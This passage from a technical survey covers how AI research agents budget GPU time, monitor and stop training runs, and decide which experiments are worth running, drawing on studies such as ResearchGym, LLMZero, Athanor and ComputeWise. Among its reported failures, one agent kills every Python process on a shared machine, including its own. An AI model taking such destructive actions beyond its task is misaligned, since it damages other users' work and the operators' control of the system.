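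Successive halving works only if early rankings roughly predict final ones. Suppose one idea scores 0.60 after ten minutes and 0.70 at the end, while another scores 0.55 after ten minutes but would finish at 0.74. If the second idea ranks in the lower half after the first round, the agent drops it and never learns that it was the better of the two. Small learning rates, strong regularisation (which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely) and large models can all cause slow starts like this.

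A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots need to be. The alternative to the tournament is to pick three ideas at random and train each fully, which takes 270 minutes. If full-run scores are normally distributed, the best of three ideas will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best of eight would score 1.42 above it, but the agent can only choose it using pilots. If pilot results have a correlation of r with full-run scores, the agent's choice will on average score about 1.42r above the mean, so the tournament does better when r exceeds about 0.6. This calculation treats the three rounds as one combined score. It also ignores seed variation in the full runs, which would lower the threshold somewhat.

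An agent that only partly trusts its pilots can give more than one idea a full run. Eight ten-minute pilots followed by full runs of the best two take 260 minutes, compared with 330 for the tournament and its full run. This plan skips the tournament's middle rounds, but the second full run protects the agent if the idea that led in the pilots later falls behind.

Results can also get worse before they get better within a single line of work. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to adjust the settings of a small model's reinforcement learning over several phases. In the best sequence found for a music-theory task, validation accuracy fell from 70.0% after the first phase to 67.2% after the second, then rose to 83.0% and 87.0%. A rule that kept only improvements would have abandoned this sequence after the second phase. The example shows the same weakness in ranking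 by early scores as a pilot that misjudges a full run, although here the settings changed between phases.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) designed *Hyperband* because nobody knows in advance how long a candidate needs before its score becomes informative. Hyperband runs successive halving several times, from many candidates with short first runs to a few candidates at full length. It calls each of these tournaments a bracket and gives them roughly equal budgets. A typical version keeps the best third in each round instead of the best half. Applied to the invented task with runs of 10, 30 and 90 minutes, it would look like this:

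| Bracket | 10-minute runs | 30-minute runs | 90-minute runs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many ideas, short first runs | 9 | 3 | 1 | 270 |
| Fewer ideas, longer first runs | none | 5 | 1 | 240 |
| Full runs only | none | none | 3 | 270 |

The last bracket still gives three ideas a fair trial if early scores are misleading, and the first finds a good idea among nine if they are reliable. For protection against either case, the agent has to run all three brackets, although one would have suited the task best. Together they take 780 minutes, more than twice what the agent has.

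In an eight-hour task, the agent must therefore choose one bracket, and it can base the choice partly on runs it has already done. The baseline run shows how the score develops over 90 minutes, and any other full run shows whether its lead or deficit at ten minutes lasted. Unlike Hyperband, which draws its candidates at random, an agent can use one round's results to propose better ideas for the next. If it does, it should start the tournament with fewer ideas and keep some of the budget for later ones.

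### Whether the model or a fixed program should divide the budget

A language model can make these choices as it works, or a conventional program can make them and call the model only for specific tasks. Fang and colleagues compared the two approaches. In LLMZero, a search program chooses which earlier training phase to build on, and a model reads the training curves and proposes new settings. Every 15 minutes, another model call decides whether to end the current run. The program also requires a minimum share of fresh starts so the search does not depend entirely on its first configuration.

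For comparison, the researchers gave an autonomous agent the same training infrastructure and let it plan its own work. They also used random search, which samples settings without learning from earlier results. The test scores below are in per cent.

| | LLMZero | Autonomous agent | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 40.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Biomedical questions | 42.6 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
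| Music theory | 82.2 | 80.0 | 74.4 |
| General science | 58.5 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| Model use, all four tasks | $48 | $3,545 | none |
| GPU-hours per task | 4,159–10,013 | 488–709 | similar to LLMZero |

The autonomous agent's model use cost 73 times as much as LLMZero's, largely because the agent carries its whole conversation through every decision, while LLMZero sends a short, fixed prompt for each one. LLMZero beat grid search, which tries a preset grid of settings, by 6% to 15% in relative terms. Grid search and random search used 4,543 to 16,846 GPU-hours, so LLMZero's advantage over them does not come from using much more hardware.

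The comparison with the autonomous agent is less clear. LLMZero used more than five times as many GPU-hours as the agent on each task, and the two systems ran on different models, Claude Opus 4.5 for LLMZero and 4.6 for the agent. The researchers stopped the agent after six to nine training iterations because of its model costs, while LLMZero could run 16. In its first eight iterations alone, LLMZero still matched or exceeded the agent on all four tasks, though on chemistry it led by only 37.4 to 37.0 and random search beat both. The researchers do not claim that LLMZero would win with equal GPU time.

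The cost of GPU time could outweigh LLMZero's savings on model use. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* puts the price of an 80 GB A100 GPU at $24 to $85 for 24 hours, or roughly $1 to $3.50 an hour. At $1 an hour, LLMZero's extra GPU time would cost at least $3,450 per task, while it saved at most $1,138 on model use. Fang and colleagues used 40 GB A100s, which may be cheaper, but LLMZero would cost less in total only if the price were below about 33 cents an hour.

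A fixed program has another advantage if it keeps track of what each step costs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, built a controller called CostAda for searches in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. CostAda maintains several groups of candidate programs, each a separate direction of search. After every step, it gives the group credit for progress, reduced according to the step's cost:

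credit = [λg + (1 − λ)d] / [1 + λ log(1 + c)]

Here λ is the share of the budget spent, g the improvement over the best program overall, d the improvement over the group's own best, and c the cost relative to a typical step. Early on, the formula rewards a group for improving on its own results, because it still has time to catch up. Near the end, it mostly rewards improvements on the overall best. The formula omits a minimum weight that keeps cost from being ignored at the start.

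Suppose half the budget is spent and two steps each improve both the group's best and the overall best by 0.03. One step costs the typical amount and the other costs six times as much. The cheaper step gets a credit of 0.022 and the more expensive one gets 0.015. The logarithm keeps the penalty fairly mild, so six times the cost reduces the credit by about a third. To choose the next group, CostAda uses a similar score that counts only improvements to the overall best, averages it over recent steps, and adds a bonus for groups it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the money runs out.

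Zhang and colleagues also prove that a controller can miss most of the possible improvement if it ignores how much of the budget each step uses. In their worst case, every direction offers the same gain per step, but all except one use κ times as much of the budget as that one. A controller that ignores this difference cannot tell which direction uses the least. With K directions and a large budget, there is some arrangement in which it achieves at most 1/K + 1/κ of the best possible improvement. With ten directions and a tenfold difference in budget use, that is 20%. A controller that tries each direction once and then follows the one with the best gain per unit of budget comes close to the optimum.

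CostAda had the best average result in all 16 combinations of eight problems and two models. In 13 of them, it needed at most half the budget to match the final result of the better of two rival controllers, neither of which adjusts to the remaining budget. Each combination had only three attempts, and the problems were tasks such as packing circles and placing points, with budgets of $1 or $5. CostAda counts only the cost of calling the model. Evaluating an idea in machine-learning research usually means training a model, so a controller for that work would have to count the cost of GPU time too.

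The strongest evidence for letting the model divide the budget comes from the study that compared one session with several attempts. The researchers also compared their single-session agent with four published systems that impose more structure, using the same models, hardware and time limits. With GLM 5.2, the agent won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the other systems. No system significantly outperformed it with any of the stronger models. According to its records, the agent tried changes across the whole training pipeline early on, then concentrated on combining models and other ways to raise the score. It also reused code and trained models from earlier experiments, which it could not have done under a program that treats every candidate as independent.

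With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, however, one of the structured systems had a higher average score than the single session, though with large uncertainty. An outside program that divides the time may therefore help weaker models more than stronger ones. The single session also cost more in model use, at $12.12 per attempt with GLM 5.2 against $1.95 for one of the structured systems, because it kept resending its growing history. In both cases, hardware cost more than model use.

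The two approaches can be combined. LLMZero's program controls the search, but its results depend heavily on how the model reads the training curves. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues hid every diagnostic signal except the reward, and average accuracy on the music-theory task fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. In the invented task, a scaffold could similarly add up the time each planned round would take and refuse to start a run that would use the time reserved for the final evaluation. The model would choose the eight ideas and could keep a slow-starting idea in the tournament if its training curve justified it.

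## Watching runs and ending them early

Once a 90-minute run has started, the agent must decide how often to check it and what would justify ending it early. It might end the run because something is broken, or because the run works properly but is heading for a poor score. The agent should rule out a fault before it judges the score, because a broken run doesn't test the idea behind it.

### Slow, stalled or crashed

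A slow run is still training, but more slowly than the agent expected. A stalled run has a live process that makes no progress, perhaps because it is stuck in a loop or waiting for data that never arrives. A crashed run has stopped with an error. The agent needs only a new time estimate for a slow run, but if the run has stalled or crashed, it needs to find the fault and start again.

One look at a run rarely settles which it is. The agent should take two readings a few minutes apart and compare them.

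| Sign | Slow | Stalled | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | new lines, but late | no new lines, or one line repeated | ends, often with an error message |
| Step count and loss | both change | neither changes | neither changes |
| Saved checkpoints | new ones, but late | no new ones | no new ones |
| Process | alive | alive | usually gone |
| GPU use | low or high | low or high | usually zero |

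An agent can use the speed measured in a pilot run to decide how long a run can go without output before it looks suspicious. In the invented task, training takes eight minutes per 1,000 steps. If the code prints a line every 100 steps, a new line should appear about every 48 seconds, and five minutes without output would mean six missing lines. But if the code also pauses training for a four-minute validation pass, a healthy run will print nothing for nearly five minutes whenever it validates. An alarm set at six or seven minutes would allow for that.

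An empty log is weaker evidence of a problem than a missing checkpoint. Many programs buffer their output, holding it in memory and writing it to the file in blocks, so a healthy run can have an empty log for some time. The agent can turn buffering off before launching the run.

A live process and a busy GPU are weak evidence that a run is making progress, because a job can show 100% GPU use while stuck in an infinite loop, as Garikaparthi and colleagues point out. Low use doesn't prove a fault either, and a monitor that ends every job with an idle GPU can end healthy ones. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded four agents training a language model over four days, and GPUs ran below 10% utilisation for 155 GPU-hours while jobs were working normally. The jobs used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a batch of answers before each update, so GPUs that finished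 their answers early had almost nothing to do until the longest answer was complete.

### Supervision failures in *ResearchGym*

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi et al., February 2026) has the most detailed record of agents misreading their own runs. Its five tasks, with 39 sub-tasks, are built from papers that won recognition at machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. They cover continual learning (learning new classes without forgetting old ones), reinforcement learning, text processing for materials science, matching images with text, and explaining predictions about time series. An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

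The agent beat the strongest baseline supplied with its task in only one of the 15 attempts. That attempt, on time-series explanation, beat the baseline by 11.5% and also beat the original paper's method. The 11.5% is an average over two measures, and the agent led on one (0.589 against 0.448) but trailed on the other (0.525 against 0.573). Across all tasks, the agent completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

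The researchers also tried several variations, with one attempt per task. In the table, a score of 1 matches the original paper's method, and a missing result counts as zero. Claude Code and Codex had 24 hours and $20.

| Set-up | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, three attempts per task | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 agent, told the paper's main idea | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 agent, with tools for parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
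| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

Knowing the main idea was not enough for the agent to beat the baselines. The researchers take this as a sign that carrying out the experiments was harder for the agent than thinking of them.

Most of the gains came early, and progress flattened after about nine hours. After that, the agent spent much of its time on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones it had already run. To test whether it needed more time, the researchers resumed the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and most attempts stayed on their plateau. The extension covered only five attempts, and each continued from its own earlier work and history, so it doesn't show that 12 hours on a fresh attempt would have been wasted, especially as repeated attempts at the same task differed so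 much.

Some of the lost time went on runs that had already failed. In one continual-learning attempt, Claude Code mistook a crashed training run for a live one. The training log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13, starting nearly eight hours after the last update. It noticed the old timestamp but decided that the output might be buffered, and it took a rise in memory use to about 20 GB as a sign that training had moved on to the next seed.

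Another agent made the opposite mistake on the reinforcement-learning task. It started three jobs in parallel, found their logs empty and concluded that they had failed. After 52 minutes it cancelled all three, and the attempt ended with an average return of zero. In both cases, checking whether a new checkpoint had been saved would have given better evidence than the log.

A log can also keep growing while an essential part of the run does nothing. One agent was training a generator to produce extra practice data for a reinforcement-learning system. The number of generated examples was zero at every checkpoint, but the agent let the long jobs continue, predicting that results would improve. Its final return was 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method. Before a long run, an agent should pick one number that must rise if the new component works, and check it in the first few minutes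 of the run.

The researchers added the tools for parallel jobs, which let an agent start work in the background, check on it and cancel it, because agents kept getting stuck waiting for long runs. With the tools, the agent produced a valid score above zero on the main sub-task of only one task, continual learning. Its score there, 0.66, was above the original agent's average but well below that agent's best attempt. On the image-and-text task, after an error message appeared in a job's output, the agent kept polling for another 22 messages until the same error came up again. On two tasks it spent its whole $10 budget in about three hours. Polling may have contributed, since every check uses tokens.

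Agents can also do damage when they clean up processes. After noticing duplicate processes, one Claude Code agent issued a command to kill every Python process on the machine, including its own. An agent should end a job using the identifier it received at launch, and the scaffold should prevent it from ending any other process.

From reading the transcripts, Garikaparthi and colleagues list seven recurring failures:

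| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | built on a method without first reproducing the baseline |
| Short-sighted tuning | adjusted settings when the results called for a larger change |
| Experiments that can't be compared | changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation |
| Early commitment | kept patching the first method that ran |
| Poor use of time and hardware | launched long runs before checking the code, or left no time for grading |
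| Confusion over parallel work | lost track of what had run, what had failed and what remained |
| Overlong histories | made more errors as the context filled up, and lost important details when summarising it |

The list doesn't include how often each failure occurred. The differences between set-ups are also very uncertain, because the main agent had only three attempts per task and each variation had one. All the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The cases are still useful as a checklist, but they are poor evidence of how often a current agent would make these mistakes.

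### Waiting without polling

Zhou and colleagues' system, Athanor, leaves much of the supervision to software. A separate service runs each job, records every change in the job's state and messages the agent when the job ends. The agent can do other work in the meantime, or wait without using tokens. It can also set a watch, a small program that wakes it when a chosen line appears in a training log.

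The researchers gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a raw 4-billion-parameter language model and gave each agent eight GPUs. After 104 hours, the agents' best model averaged 67.3 on six development tasks, up from 15.9 at the start. The developer's instruction-tuned version averaged slightly less, at 66.5. The agents ran 500 jobs, of which 26 failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' programs.

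The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs. Reasoning took 3.6%, or about 15 of the whole team's roughly 416 hours. A typical turn of work lasted four seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours.

This waiting left little hardware unused. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and less than 1% of GPU time was idle time caused by waiting for an agent. More time was lost inside the jobs, as the GPUs were computing for about 75% of the available hours, by their reported utilisation. Besides the 155 GPU-hours at very low use, jobs and evaluations spent about 90 GPU-hours starting up. An agent in this campaign would have saved more compute by making its jobs efficient than by thinking faster.

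We can't tell from one successful campaign how much of this was due to the messages and watches. These agents also had a newer model and far more hardware than those in *ResearchGym*. If a run hangs before it prints the expected line, the watch never wakes the agent, so the agent should also set an alarm that goes off when the run has printed nothing for too long.

### Rules for ending a weak run

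Programs that tune training settings automatically have long needed rules for ending runs that work but look unpromising. Unlike successive halving, the median stopping rule can evaluate each run in progress by comparing it with finished runs. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of tuning methods, credits the rule to Golovin and colleagues' 2017 work on Vizier, Google's tuning service.

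Suppose higher scores are better, and a run has reported the scores y₁ to yₜ. The rule takes the best of these. For every completed run, it also takes the average of the scores reported up to the same point. It ends the current run if

max(y₁, …, yₜ) < median of the completed runs' averages up to t.

This is more lenient than it may look. While scores are rising, a run's average is below its latest score, so a new run can trail the others somewhat without being stopped.

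Other versions are stricter. The rule in *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) compares the run's current score with the median score of earlier runs at the same point. *Automated Hyperparameter Optimization Challenge at CIKM 2021 AnalyticCup* (2021) describes a competition entry that checked each run once, at its seventh iteration, and ended it if it ranked outside the top half.

Learning-curve extrapolation uses the scores so far to predict where the run will finish. One method fits several standard curve shapes to the scores by least squares and combines them. The version in *Open Source Vizier* (2022) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely values as well as a best guess. It learns from completed runs and from the current run's scores, and it ends the run if

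P(final score > best score so far | scores reported) < δ,

where δ is a small probability.

Whether to end a run early depends on the uncertainty of its forecast as well as the predicted score. Suppose the best finished run scored 0.73 and the forecast for the current one is 0.70. If the forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the current run has about a 7% chance of taking the lead. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance is about 0.1%. A rule that ends runs with less than a 5% chance of taking the lead would let the run continue in the first case and end it in the second.

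In the experiments reported in *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning*, the median rule did at least as well as more elaborate predictions from linear and random-forest models, and often better. The comparison did not include the Gaussian process or the curve-fitting method.

The SageMaker paper warns that the median rule can stop runs that start slowly but would improve later, as can ranking pilot runs. Extrapolation can cause the same error if the completed runs all started fast, because the model has no example of a late rise to learn from.

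Tuning systems protect against this by setting a minimum length for every run and by letting some runs finish before the rule takes effect. The SageMaker designers considered waiting for ten completed runs. The competition entry waited for 40 because full runs gave its search program more accurate information, although ending runs early would have let it try more configurations. An agent in the invented task has time for at most five full runs, too few to meet either threshold. It can still use the median to pick out runs to examine more closely, but the median alone isn't enough reason to end one.

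A fair comparison must also account for differences in machine speed, because two runs that are 30 minutes old may have done very different amounts of training. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026), which studied a method that evolves neural networks, used 14 machines with varying processors and therefore counted generations instead of minutes. The researchers derived their threshold from one set of trials and tested it on new ones. An agent can take a similar precaution by writing down its stopping rule before the run starts, so that it can't choose a threshold to suit a result it has already seen.

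### A worked case

Suppose the agent in the invented task has spent 180 minutes on two full runs, 70 on debugging and 30 on the current run, for a total of 280. All the scores below are invented.

| Run | Minute 10 | Minute 20 | Minute 30 | Average so far | Minute 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.567 | 0.70 |
| First new idea | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.587 | 0.72 |
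| Current run | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.513 | unknown |

With two completed runs, the median is the midpoint of their averages, 0.577. The current run's best score is 0.56, so the median rule would end it. A run that had reached 0.60 would continue under this rule but not under the stricter SageMaker version, which would compare its score with 0.63.

After setting aside time for the final evaluation and slack, the agent has 152 minutes left. If it lets the current run finish, which takes another 60 minutes, it will have 92 left, enough for one full run of an idea it has not tested. If it ends the run now, it can use those 60 minutes for six pilots and then do a full run of the best one.

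To compare the two plans, assume that new ideas finish at 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that pilot results correlate at 0.6 with full-run scores. A full run of an untested idea would then raise the best score of 0.72 by about 0.004 on average, counting runs that don't beat it as zero gain. A full run of the leading pilot would raise it by about 0.010, so running the six pilots first adds about 0.006 to the expected gain. If the current run would finish 0.02 above the best score whenever it beat it, it would need about a 30% chance of beating it to justify its remaining hour.

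The current run's chance of reaching 0.72 looks much smaller. Both earlier runs gained 0.08 between minute 30 and the end, and the same gain would take the current run to 0.64. If the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.04, then 0.72 is two standard deviations above the forecast. The run then has about a 2% chance of reaching 0.72, so the agent should end it.

The answer could change if the agent had a reason to expect a slow start, such as a much lower learning rate. It should then check how fast the score is rising as well as the size of the gap. Here, the current run gained 0.04 in its last ten minutes, the same as the others did at that stage, so it isn't catching up. If it had gained 0.08, the agent would have a reason to wait for another reading.

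The agent can also pause the run instead of killing it, in case the run is only slow to improve. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (2019) includes policies that suspend runs and resume them later. In the invented task, the agent would save a checkpoint at minute 30, which takes some disk space, and start the pilots. If all six turned out badly, it could finish the paused run in about 62 minutes, including two minutes to reload the data.

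### Finding out why a run is weak

A low score can come from a bug in the code rather than a flaw in the method. In one continual-learning attempt in *ResearchGym*, the agent stayed below 12% of the baseline's accuracy for five hours. In the sixth hour it fixed a numerical problem and jumped to 93%. Any sensible stopping rule would rightly have ended the earlier runs, but the method was worth running again with the bug fixed.

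The way an agent records a stopped run affects what it tries next. The competition entry gave each stopped configuration the median of all observed results, so that its search program would not immediately propose a similar one. This assumes the configuration was bad. An agent can keep a more accurate record by noting when it ended the run, the score at that point and the likely reason.

An agent in the Athanor campaign ended a healthy run after working out why it wasn't helping. The language model it was training often repeated itself when it always chose the most likely next word, which five of the six development tasks required. The agent began reinforcement learning to correct this and set up a watch for the first validation results. After 25 training steps, scores on four kinds of task had barely changed, and the mathematics score had fallen from 0.36 to 0.23.

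The agent then wrote a short program to find repetitive answers by checking how far their text could be compressed. All 26 of the instruction-following answers that had hit the length limit were repetitive, as were 33 of 55 such answers to logic puzzles. During training, however, the model generated text with some randomness and rarely repeated itself. It therefore got almost no practice at avoiding repetition, and more steps of the same training were unlikely to help.

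The agent stopped the job after two hours and 40 minutes. It changed the training so that the model wrote a quarter of its answers without randomness, and it rebuilt the set of training problems. By step 20 of the new run, repetitive validation answers had fallen from 86 to 18. The full development score later rose from 49.7 to 57.3, though some of the gain may have come from the new problems.

In the same campaign, the agent cancelled a reinforcement-learning run with extra logic puzzles after accuracy fell within ten steps, from 0.67 to 0.61 on logic and from 0.52 to 0.45 on mathematics. This decision is harder to judge. It may well have been right, but the best training sequence that LLMZero found for music theory also got worse before it improved. An agent that cancels a run gets no feedback on whether the run would have turned out well. Researchers could measure how often agents cancel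 good runs by saving a checkpoint at each cancellation, then finishing a random sample of those runs after the attempt is over.

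## Judging whether another run would be informative

Even a run that finishes without errors can waste GPU time if the agent would have done the same thing next whatever the score. Before launching a run, the agent should be able to name a possible result that would change a later choice. The expected gain from that change must also exceed what the agent could gain by using the same minutes for something else.

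### The value of information

Ronald Howard set out the standard formula in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Applied to a run, it is

value of the run = E_y[ max_a E(score | a, y) ] − max_a E(score | a)

where a is a choice open to the agent, y is a possible result of the run and E means the expected value. The last term is the best score the agent can expect if it chooses now. The first is the best it can expect if it chooses after seeing the result, averaged over all possible results. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result, and it is zero if the same choice is best in every case. The cost of the run comes off separately.

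Suppose the agent in the invented task has time for one more full run and must train its final model with one of two methods. The current method scores 0.70. An alternative scores 0.74 with probability 0.3 and 0.66 otherwise, for an expected score of 0.684. Without further evidence, the agent should keep the current method, but it could first run a ten-minute pilot of the alternative. The table compares a pilot that correctly shows whether the alternative is better 80% of the time with one that is correct 60% of the time.

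| | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good pilot result | 38% | 46% |
| Chance that the alternative is better, given a good result | 63% | 39% |
| Expected score of the alternative, given a good result | 0.711 | 0.691 |
| Best choice after a good result | switch | keep the current method |
| Value of the pilot | 0.004 | 0 |

With the better pilot, the agent switches 38% of the time and gains 0.0105 on average when it does, so the pilot raises the expected score by 0.004. With the weaker one, even a good result leaves the alternative below 0.70, so the agent would keep the current method anyway. A pilot has to be right more than 70% of the time to raise the expected score here, and a perfect one would raise it by 0.012. At the earlier prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $10 per 0.01 of score, the better pilot is worth $4 and costs 50 cents. It would cost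 more than it was worth if it took longer than 80 minutes.

The answer changes if the agent already has a trained model that scores 0.70. It can then train the alternative in full and submit whichever model is better, for an expected gain of 0.012. In that case, a pilot helps only by showing when to spend the 90 minutes on something else. If another use of that time would gain 0.010, the better pilot is again worth about 0.004, and the weaker one is worth 0.0006.

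Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to a system's own computation in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). More computation has value only if it might change what the system does. Evaluating every possible sequence of computations would take too long, so the book offers two shortcuts, according to CogSci Summaries, a site of reading notes. A meta-greedy system considers one step of computation at a time, and the single-step assumption values that step as if the system would act immediately afterwards.

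These shortcuts can undervalue a series of runs. A pilot that is right 69% of the time, just under the threshold in the first example, is worth nothing alone. Two such pilots are worth 0.003 together if their errors are independent, because two good results would justify switching. The errors may not be independent, though, since a method that starts slowly will look weak in every short pilot.

### Whether models weigh the cost of finding out

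Agents rarely have such probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model weighs what it loses by exploring against its uncertainty, and whether giving it explicit probabilities helps. The simplest test is a version of the Pandora's Box puzzle. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can name a box and finish, or first check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1.

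The best policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check that box. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the model should guess at once, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. If γ is 0.9, checking first raises the expected reward to 0.86.

The researchers ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 of these puzzles, with and without the probabilities, and with its reasoning mode on and off.

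| Set-up | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The jump from 23% to 94% is partly due to missing information, because the model in the 23% set-up had not received the probabilities that the best policy depends on. The two set-ups with probabilities make a more informative comparison. The probabilities were almost useless until the model reasoned about them, but with reasoning even a small model could work out when to stop checking.

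The gains were much smaller when the probabilities had to be estimated. In a question-answering test, the model could answer from memory or look up a document for a penalty. Its confidence was badly miscalibrated, so Ding and colleagues corrected it using held-out questions and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In a third test, the model had to load a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file name. It could test the format first or run its code straight away, and the relative penalties for the two varied. Format probabilities from a small trained predictor raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240.

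Reinforcement learning on the third task helped more, but without the probabilities the model did not learn to adapt to costs. It always tested the format before running any code, even when running the code would have revealed the format at a lower cost. When training included the probabilities, the model varied its approach with the costs, and the reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

None of these tasks involves training a model for 90 minutes, and newer models may need less help. For machine-learning research, the approach suggests that a scaffold should record how often pilot results held up in full runs and show that record to the agent. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a system that collects lessons from earlier experiments to help choose new ones. On 25 research topics, the system scored 13.1% higher than the strongest rival and used 11.4% fewer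 tokens. The token saving doesn't show whether it also avoided useless experiments.

### Runs that could no longer change the answer

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measured how much GPU time agents spend on runs that their task does not need. The researchers built a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs at their original speed, so the right answer to each task was known and only the agent's choices varied. Across nine tasks and eight models, agents used 52% of GPU time for necessary work and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. The researchers chose these tasks because agents wasted time on them, so the percentages don't estimate how common such waste is.

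In one task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, met a training-time limit and a loss target. Eight could be ruled out within half an hour of their first run, but Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end. It reached the right answer after 19.0 hours, compared with 4.0 for a careful schedule, and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time. Over all twelve attempts at this task, 68% of GPU time went to optimisers that their own results had already ruled out. The task files asked for five runs per optimiser, but an agent could have started all five, stopped each one as soon as its log showed the outcome, and finished in 6.5 hours.

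Agents also repeated runs unnecessarily when they had to compare three optimisers to a stated level of confidence. They spent 22% of GPU time on repeats after the comparison was settled, and another 18% on extra repeats of one method while the others still had too few.

Telling agents to keep every GPU busy until all the runs finished raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26% on the tasks where the researchers tried it. Making the agent write a plan first worked better. The plan listed the purpose of each job and the check that could rule out each candidate with the least compute. A program then ran those checks first and cancelled any jobs they made unnecessary.

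In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find methods that scored within 2 points of an uncompressed model on every workload. Half an hour in, one candidate scored 59.96 against the uncompressed model's 62.42, so the agent rejected it. The program then cancelled the candidate's remaining evaluations, including one that would have taken 8.1 hours. The attempt took 4.5 hours, while an attempt by the same model without the plan took 9.7 hours.

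Across five models, the plan and program together removed 82% of the extra time the agents took compared with the reference schedules. Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned both on the same nine tasks, so the saving on other tasks may be smaller. In the comparison of three optimisers, the program could stop early only at checks the agent had scheduled in its plan, and only 27 of 48 plans included any. An agent that schedules checks must use stricter thresholds than for a single final test, because each extra check raises the chance that noise produces a false winner.

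### How many seeds a comparison needs

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times with identical settings except for the random seeds. The results varied substantially, and the starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation.

Suppose the agent wants to show that one method beats another by δ, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real gain of that size four times out of five, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the noise is normal, each method needs

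n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. In the invented task σ is 0.01, so a gain of 0.01 takes about 16 runs per method. The 32 runs would use 48 GPU-hours, six times the whole budget. With three seeds per method, the agent can reliably detect only a gain of about 0.023. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the agent already knows σ. If it has to estimate the noise from the same six runs, the figure is nearer 0.03.

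An agent needs this much evidence to claim that a method is better, but not to choose which version to submit. Suppose two versions score 0.725 and 0.720 in one run each, and the final scoring will retrain the submitted version with a new seed. If true differences between such versions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, repeating both runs would raise the expected score by only about 0.001. The repeats would change the choice about a third of the time, but usually for a tiny gain. They would also take three hours, while the untested idea in the earlier worked case offered a gain of 0.004 in half that time, so the agent should submit the higher-scoring version without repeating the runs.

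If the agent submits the trained model itself, a lucky seed can be a real advantage because the submitted model keeps the weights that seed produced, so a repeat run is another chance at a better model. If the first model was average for its method and the validation score measures quality accurately, one more seed adds about 0.004.

### Accepting changes on a single run

An agent that keeps every change with a higher score will collect many that don't help. *PACE* (2026) studied agents that edit themselves and keep edits that improve a noisy score. Agents that kept every apparent improvement accepted 13 to 21 edits per attempt, but 72% to 100% of those edits showed no real improvement when the researchers rechecked them without sampling noise. Keeping them lowered the weakest agent's accuracy on new data by 4.9 points, but did no net harm to the strongest. With each statistical test the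 researchers tried, agents accepted fewer than one edit per attempt.

A strict test can reject so many real improvements that the final system ends up worse than if some false ones had been accepted. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared eight acceptance rules over 30 seeds. Taking the best measured result improved the final system by 7.04 percentage points, although it accepted some changes that were not improvements. A Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence the more comparisons there are, yielded only 2.35 points because it rejected so many real gains. The paper's own rule yielded 7.02 points and avoided most of the false acceptances in the individual results the paper lists.

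Some systems save runs by repeating only the doubtful cases. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that estimates the noise, σ, from repeated runs of the same code. The team accepts a gain above 2σ at once. It reruns anything smaller with a second seed and keeps the change only if both runs beat the current best version. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) also measures the noise first, then reruns its best result with new seeds and reports the average of the reruns instead of the original score.

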